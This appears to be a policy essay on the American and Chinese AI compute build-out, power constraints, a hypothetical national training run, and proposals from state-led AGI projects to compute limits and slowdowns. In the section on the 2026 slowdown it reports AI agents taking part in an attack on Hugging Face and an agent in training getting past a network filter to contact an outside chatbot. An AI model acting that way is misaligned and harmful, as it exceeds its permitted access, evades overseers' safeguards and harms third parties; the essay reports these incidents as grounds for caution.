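A government that put AI first would have to overrule a good deal of resistance, including from state governments. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres to keep residents from paying for power lines built for customers who might never arrive. New York officials have also opposed the Constitution pipeline, and the federal grant of $42 million does not remove their objections. Pennsylvania's governor challenged PJM's auction rules and won the cap on capacity prices.

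Federal regulators also declined to give PJM more control over data centres. In March FERC rejected a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse large customers it was unable to serve reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). In August PJM proposed a compromise under which new large customers could either bring their own generating capacity or agree to use less power when an emergency was approaching.

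FERC rejected both parts of the compromise on October 9, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. It approved only a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more. FERC found that the plan for cutting power would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and seemed to discriminate against large customers. PJM cannot yet move large customers to backup power routinely, but four days later Wright's federal emergency order let it do so for a few days.

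One of the commissioners, David Rosner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said states should write the rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Texas already has a 2025 state law that requires new sites of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand when the grid runs short. The PJM region covers 13 states, and each could write different rules.

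The courts have limited federal power as well. On September 11 a federal appeals court threw out the first order that had kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. It found no emergency of the kind Section 202(c) requires, and called the provision a "limited backstop mechanism". Obeying the orders had cost a net $259 million by the end of June. In November the Energy Department issued another order for the same plant without mentioning the ruling, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). The ruling has made the legal basis for such orders much weaker, though it has not closed the plant.

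A real war might not help data centres either. War on the Rocks cites an estimate that the PJM region has half of American aluminium capacity, 55% of titanium and 31% of steel. Developers plan 48.5 GW of data centres there, equal to roughly 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. If the country had to make far more missiles and drones, weapons factories and data centres would compete for the same electricity. A president would then have to decide whether AI was part of the war effort or a civilian use that had to give way, as car production did in 1942.

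### State direction in China

China's government directs data-centre construction much more openly. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered new sites towards inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Planners chose Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has a large data centre, as one of the clusters. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of the national grid and can build lines before customers have signed contracts. In 2024 China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, almost a third of total US capacity, though most of it was solar and wind, which cannot run all day.

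Chinese officials also influence which chips companies buy. In 2025 the government reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and some provinces offered them cheaper electricity if they did. This reserves demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, but it also makes the data centres less efficient, which the electricity subsidies partly offset.

China therefore comes much closer to passing the test of state direction, although private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance still decide much of their own spending. It still has less AI computing than the United States, because officials can have power lines built but not the chipmaking machines that only ASML makes. Planners have also made mistakes, and many of the data centres that local governments encouraged in 2023 and 2024 reportedly stood half empty. China's experience suggests that state direction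 works well for power and land, where American developers wait longest, but cannot quickly replace a missing supplier.

### An American programme on paper

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI how much more computing the United States would get if it took charge of its build-out, as the Review Commission proposed in 2024. They imagined a government project that pooled private companies' AI computing and spent as large a share of GDP as NASA did at the height of Apollo. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

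That share of GDP comes to $244 billion a year, and they assumed three years of spending. They allowed 80% for hardware. In the first year, each dollar would buy 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which works out at about $45,000 for an H100. Chips would then give 30% more computing per dollar each year, so three years of spending would buy 3.99 times as much as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). Using 8-bit numbers would double the speed, and the chips would reach 40% of it in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

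0.8 × $244 billion × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is about 300 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote. It would take the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.

Their second method starts from what American companies would buy anyway. They extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and multiplied it by the American share of the world's AI computing. This gave spending of about $230 billion a year and a national stock of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on all these chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and number format from their first method, the result is 1.9 × 10²⁹, which matches their main conclusion of 2 × 10²⁹.

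Private developers would take longer to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4's training run, still the largest with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year from there, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ in the spring of 2029, or in late 2029 if it grows fourfold. A government run that finished at the end of 2027 would therefore be between 15 months and almost two years ahead of them, slightly less than the two years Berg and Ho claimed.

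### Power for 27 million chips

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, a little more than the world's largest nuclear plant can produce, and concluded that power would not be the bottleneck. But 7.4 GW is only 274 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas an H100 in a server accounts for 1,275 watts.

Better chips explain part of the difference. Berg and Ho assumed that energy efficiency would improve by 40% a year. With a site overhead of 10%, each H100 starts at about 1,400 watts, and two years of improvement reduce that to about 720. The rest of the difference seems to come from mistakenly multiplying the power by 0.4, the utilisation they list among the assumptions behind the power figure. A chip that reaches 40% of its rated arithmetic speed still draws much more than 40% of its power, because memory and network links are working while it waits for data.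 The site also needs enough capacity for moments when all the chips are busy.

Without that factor, the programme needs 18.5 GW, or 685 watts per H100-equivalent. The table compares this with the largest sites of late 2026, using the same 10% overhead.

| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the utilisation factor | 685 | 18.5 GW |
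| As efficient as Stargate Abilene | 890 | 24 GW |
| As efficient as Colossus 2 | 930 | 25 GW |
| As efficient as New Carlisle | 1,390 | 38 GW |

The corrected figure is lower than at any of these sites, but it is plausible for a programme that buys many of its chips in 2027. The cost of data centres also supports it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. At that price, a site with 18.5 GW of total power would cost about $740 billion, close to the $690 billion that Berg and Ho's second method implies over three years. A 7.4 GW site would cost about $300 billion, so their power figure is too low for their own budget.

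Their conclusion about power does not hold for a single site. They pointed out that developers planned to add 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027, but that is less than half of the corrected figure of 18.5 GW. They also suggested expanding the projects planned at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Beyond what those projects already planned to use, their original figure would have required roughly 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. With the corrected figure, the shares are 10% and 29%. New turbines ordered in late 2026 would arrive too late for a run in 2027, unless the government moved the site ahead of other customers.

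Berg and Ho thought the government could also use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations. That would be legally doubtful, because Congress let the Act's title on requisitioning property lapse in 1953. The president could try to use Title I to allocate the electricity instead, but the power companies would probably sue, as others did over the Campbell plant.

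The government could get round the problem by building a 7.4 GW site and training for longer. The site would hold about 10.8 million H100-equivalents, which could do the same work in 250 days instead of 100, so the model would be ready about five months later. Alternatively, the government could leave the chips where they are and link the sites. American AI data centres probably already had about 15 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so by 2027 they should have enough for 27 million H100-equivalents. But nobody has publicly trained a model across sites at anything like this scale.

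### More chips and a later start

The supply of chips has grown slightly faster than Berg and Ho expected. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million in 2026. Other designers' chips probably bring the total to around 50 million by the end of 2026. If half are in the United States and the newest take up to six months to install, the country could have close to 27 million in use by the middle of 2027. That leaves just enough time for a 100-day run before the end of 2027.

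Government funding would add much less than it would have in 2025. The programme's $244 billion a year is a third of what four companies plan to spend in 2026. The government would also be bidding against those companies for scarce memory and packaging, so much of the extra money could go into higher prices.

A programme that only bought new chips would also no longer have a head start over private developers, because nobody began it in 2025. If the government started buying chips in January 2027, then on Berg and Ho's assumptions about prices it would have enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by about the end of 2028 and would finish training in the spring of 2029. On current trends, a private developer would reach that size between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

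To finish by the end of 2027, the government would have to take over chips that companies already use. Title I covers services as well as goods, so the president might be able to do this by placing priority orders for cloud computing and paying for them. A run using 27 million H100-equivalents would take nearly every AI chip in the country for more than three months, including those that answer ChatGPT users, recommend videos and choose advertisements. Anthropic alone would lose about $13 billion of revenue over 100 days at its second-quarter 2026 rate. This would be conversion in the wartime sense, which the build-out has not involved so far.

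A smaller version would pool only the frontier developers' chips. At the end of 2025 the five largest developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI had. Training compute that grows four- or fivefold a year takes nine to eleven months to grow by a factor of 3.5. Berg and Ho also estimated that pooling by itself would bring the largest run forward by about a year. Pooling chips accounts for most of what full direction could still add to the size of a training run, and extra spending for little of it.

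Even that gain depends on the run working. Developers normally test a new method at several intermediate sizes before committing to a very large run, and a programme that jumped several hundredfold at once would have to shorten or skip those tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much smaller jump, took more time and staff than the company had expected. Berg and Ho also recognise that Congress might agree to such a programme only because of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off most of the chips the programme needed.

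## What each side asks governments to do

A national training run is one of several things people want from governments. Aschenbrenner and the Review Commission want the state to lead the build-out, while two think tanks want it mainly to remove obstacles for companies. Others want to limit the race, or to regulate data centres like any other heavy industry.

### State leadership

Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence placed under a government chain of command because he believes it would decide wars. In Situational Awareness, he compares letting a chief executive control it with letting one command the nuclear arsenal. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials, whereas in the 1940s even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb project.

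He would add two international agreements. Under the first, close allies would pool their researchers, chips and factories, as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement. Under the second, other countries would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own. He would like this to begin a couple of years before superintelligence arrives, because merging the laboratories and securing them against spies would take time.

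The Commission's plan is vaguer. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how the government and companies could work together, according to ThePrint, but the government could speed up permits without a Manhattan Project.

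The programme also lacks a clear end point. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* quotes the Commission, which defines AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains". The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when a bomb exploded. Experts could argue for years about whether an AI system meets the Commission's definition, and a top priority rating could stay in place all that time.

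A year later the Commission put more weight on controlling technology. The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to combine the export control and sanctions offices of several departments into a single agency. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the Commission also wanted Chinese customers to rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them, and chips to carry tracking technology. Another recommendation, on the race in AI and other technologies, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission still wanted an AGI programme.

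Critics of state leadership think it could create the race it is supposed to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who found that governments failed to eliminate the existential threats of the 20th century because they saw these as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. If American officials treat AI as a weapon, Chinese officials have more reason to do the same. A freelance journalist also complains in The Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

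Aschenbrenner answers that he is describing what will happen whether people like it or not. But a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, and the Commission made its recommendation only five months after he published his essays, though the timing doesn't prove that he influenced it. His better reply is that a large lead would give the United States time to solve safety problems before anyone else caught up. That could be true, but China would have to trust an offer to share the benefits made by a country that was openly racing to get the technology first.

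He also admits he is "not confident" that a government project would handle the dangers competently. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, a merger would bring all the compromised staff and systems into one project. The government could guard one project more easily than several, but a single leak could expose everything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven features that would make a project under direct government control safer. Aschenbrenner expects officials to act in a hurry, so they would need something like that list before a crisis.

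### Faster building by private companies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also wants the largest AI sites to be in the United States but would leave companies to build them. In early 2025 it proposed "Special Compute Zones", where developers could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The zones might eventually total tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

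IFP proposes that the government offer AI companies land, faster permits, loans and priority for scarce equipment in return for protecting their models from foreign spies. IFP argues that companies now spend too little on security because a company that spends more may fall behind a rival that doesn't, while the whole country suffers if China steals a model.

By Carnegie's estimate of the cost of delay, getting 5 GW running a year sooner would be worth roughly $27 billion to the owners, which suggests the government could ask for expensive security in return. The owners should accept unless the security work itself takes up the time saved. Cheap electricity would be a much weaker incentive, because power costs so little compared with chips.

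IFP also wants the government to share the risk of new power sources. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, had agreed to sell electricity to a group of utilities in Utah. When costs rose, NuScale asked for a price about 50% higher and a commitment to buy three times as much of the output, and the utilities pulled out. IFP calculates that 5 GW of geothermal power would take 1,500 wells, which the American drilling industry could easily supply. But IFP assumes that each set of three wells produces 10 MW, and a pilot project by the company Fervo had produced 3.5 MW.

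The most questionable part of the plan is its approach to environmental reviews. IFP suggests using the Defense Production Act and other national security provisions to shorten reviews, keep some secret and make lawsuits harder to win. It expected judges to defer to the government on national security, but they did not in the Campbell coal plant case, which involved a different law. Secrecy could also increase opposition. In an NBC News survey cited by Yau and colleagues, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. IFP could reply that local opponents have less say over remote federal land, but that should also reduce the need for secrecy.

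Phillips-Robins and colleagues want faster building without priority orders, which they think could misfire because the technology changes quickly. They would charge developers a fee at each stage of the queue for a grid connection. People in the industry told them that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. Governments could also let companies trade places in the queue, or move a project forward if it brings clean power or agrees to use less electricity when the grid is under strain.

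Most of their proposals are for democracies in general. They estimate that a data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. It takes only 22 in the United Arab Emirates, but they warn against relying on the Gulf. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Instead, they want democracies to speed up approvals for each other's investments, agree on common safety tests and give each other better access to chips.

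They say they want democracies to gain a relative lead, without a faster build-out overall. Whether that is possible depends on what limits the build-out. If memory limits the number of AI chips, as it did in 2026, a faster permit in Germany mostly attracts chips that would have gone elsewhere. If power is the limit, the same permit adds to the worldwide build-out. Moving chips from the Gulf to Germany doesn't reduce China's supply, because export controls already keep most of the best chips out of China. Those controls probably matter more than permits for the lead over China.

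### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, though they accept that superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the United States could not hide such a large project and that China would not wait for it to succeed. China could hack the training run or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

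They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining how they would respond to a threatening project, building data centres away from cities and eventually allowing inspections. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.

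Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger and expects the government to have to defend data centres against sabotage or outright attack. He would strengthen the defences, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would avoid provoking an attack. Iran's strikes show that an attacker can reach a data centre, but they came during a war, so they are weak evidence of whether China would start a war over a training run.

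It is much harder to know when to sabotage an AI project than when to respond to a missile launch. A government can't easily tell whether a rival's training run will produce superintelligence or a better coding assistant, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If the developer trains across many sites, there is also no single target to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that states will be able to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, so they should discuss the rules first. That is a good reason for talks and inspections, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep anyone safe.

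### Limits that inspectors could check

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling chips and data centres. Inspectors can check computing more easily than research, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, locate them using power records and satellite images, and visit large sites to check for training runs above an agreed size.

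Such a limit would gradually weaken as training an equally good model took less computing and power. Suppose two governments agree to inspect every run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's. A 100-day run at that threshold would take roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents and 260 MW. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a developer could train an equally good model two years later with 32,000 H100-equivalents, a ninth as many. If chips also kept becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, the run would need about 15 MW.

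Splitting a training run across sites causes a similar problem. A 260 MW run spread over ten sites needs only 26 MW at each, and outside analysts already miss many sites below 100 MW. If developers could spread training over 100 locations, they would find power much more easily, as Aschenbrenner noted in his Situational Awareness essay on clusters, but inspectors would have to find 100 sites.

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to check many more companies. Counting chips at the factory is more reliable, because better algorithms don't affect the maker's records. A limit could still slow the most advanced developers, who usually need the most computing, even if others later reached the same level with less. The delay would last some years, and governments would have to make use of that time.

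A count of chips doesn't show who is using them. China's military has been seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other countries, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report on the Commission's 2026 findings. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule intended to stop this. The Commission's earlier idea of renting chips to China instead of selling them could therefore work only if the owner checked who was renting the chips and what for. USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) lists weak coordination between allies and uneven enforcement among the faults of existing export controls.

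Limits on training would also leave some of China's advantages intact. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, points out that these models need less computing to use. Chinese manufacturers can deploy them widely and collect industrial data without the best chips. This is a serious objection if the limits are meant to keep China behind, but it matters less if they are meant to stop either country from training a dangerous model.

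### The call to slow down in 2026

Some developers slowed down voluntarily in 2026 after security incidents. In July, nearly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). OpenAI then kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on hold until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

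Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead for democracies makes AI safer, because a close race tempts developers to cut corners. But these incidents happened while the United States had a very large lead over China in computing. Competition between American companies may create much of the same temptation.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

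A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. An agreement between companies would be more stable, but without government approval it could break competition law, and the leading companies might use it to hold back newcomers. Independent evaluators and public rules would reduce that danger.

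President Trump refused to slow the industry down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On September 29 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed or hidden, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a training run.

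A pause in training doesn't slow the build-out either. If a developer stopped training for six months while its stock of chips kept growing as fast as the world's, it would have 1.8 times as many chips when it started again. It would have had time to improve its safeguards, but its next model could also be a bigger jump from the last one. To slow the growth of computing as well, governments would have to limit chips or data centres.

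The United States and China took a smaller step in September, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if the two never agree on limits.

### Rules for an ordinary industry

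People who see AI as an investment boom or an ordinary technology can rely mostly on rules that governments already apply to other industries. Like a steelworks, a data centre can pollute the air or leave a utility with power lines that nobody needs.

Large-load tariffs, such as AEP Ohio's, address the first problem. Suppose a utility spends $120 million on lines for a 100 MW data centre and plans to recover the money over 30 years, at $4 million a year before interest. If the company leaves after a ten-year contract, other customers must pay the remaining $80 million unless someone else needs the lines. The utility could instead recover the full cost during the contract by charging $12 million a year, which the site in the Carnegie model earns in about two days.

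Developers could avoid a strict tariff by building in another state. But a company that cares mainly about speed should accept one if it removes speculative projects from the queue. A small developer may find the collateral harder to provide than Amazon would.

Financial regulators could similarly make insurers and private credit funds report how much they would lose if an AI developer and a guarantor such as Google or Broadcom got into financial trouble at the same time. The reports would show where losses might fall while there was still time to limit them, though they wouldn't prevent a crash.

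Pollution rules are harder to enforce when speed is valuable, because a site's owner has a strong reason to run gas turbines before anyone has studied their effects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster permits for cleaner on-site power, such as solar panels with batteries, which would give companies a reason to choose it. Neighbours would still need regulators to enforce the limits on turbines.

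For misuse of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to keeping the technology in a few hands. Resilience means helping institutions withstand and recover from harm. The Hugging Face attack can support either side. Stronger security would protect a company from human hackers as well as AI agents, but hundreds of agents can act faster than most institutions adapt. Resilience is necessary anyway, because somebody will eventually misuse a model that governments failed to control, but it may not be enough for the most capable models.

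Yau and colleagues want much more public control. They propose a national planning authority that would slow the build-out and close surplus private data centres, while public bodies would build their own computing and invest in electricity for other needs. They would also break up technology monopolies, tax large companies more and ban the most harmful uses of AI. A federal jobs guarantee would protect workers whose jobs AI replaced.

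Phillips-Robins and colleagues object to the moratorium on data centres proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They say that halting construction would give up the benefits of AI and leave AI development to authoritarian countries. The first year of a halt would probably reduce the American lead less than this suggests. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 14%. If China tripled its computing in that year while the United States added nothing, it would have 42 units for every 75 American ones, and it would struggle to triple without imported chips. A second year like that would put China ahead. Some chips meant for American sites would also go to the Gulf.

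Yau and colleagues reject the idea of a race, so they would not accept this test. A harder objection for them is that public planners can also build things nobody needs, as local governments in China did with data centres in 2023 and 2024. They could reply that the American public already carries some of the risk and should get some control in return.

### Which proposals need the wartime comparison

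A priority rating is useful when an essential buyer cannot get what it needs by paying more. AI companies are usually among the highest bidders for turbines and memory, so a rating would often give them equipment they could have bought anyway. It would do more for a small utility that they had outbid.

Priority ratings could still matter to a new government project, because SK Hynix has effectively sold out of memory through 2029 and a latecomer might not get enough at any price. But American law cannot make a factory in South Korea or Taiwan fill rated orders first. The War Production Board could ration steel because the mills were in the United States, whereas only one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Micron, is American.

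| Proposal | What has to be true | Does it need the wartime comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| National AGI project | Superintelligence is close, and companies cannot protect or control it | Yes, to justify merging companies and spending trillions |
| Priority ratings | Prices cannot deal with a shortage in time, and the supplier is under American law | Mostly |
| IFP's compute zones | Security or power is worth more to the country than to companies | Only for the defence powers, not for land or loans |
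| Carnegie's faster queues | Avoidable delays hold back useful projects | No |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals can recognise a dangerous project and stop it | No, but it assumes AI can decide wars |
| Limits on computing | A few companies make the chips, and inspectors can find them | No |
| Large-load tariffs | A data centre may leave before it has paid for its power lines | No |
| Public planning | Public bodies would choose better projects than investors do | No, but it would use similar powers |

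A war would make limits on computing much harder to enforce, because each side would hide its data centres and refuse inspections. The limits would weaken even in peacetime if Chinese factories could make advanced chips without foreign machines.

Yau and colleagues want to slow the build-out, but the public planning authority they propose would direct it far more than any measure the Energy Department has taken. The authority would also move electricity and money from private data centres to other uses, which would come closer to wartime conversion than the build-out itself has.
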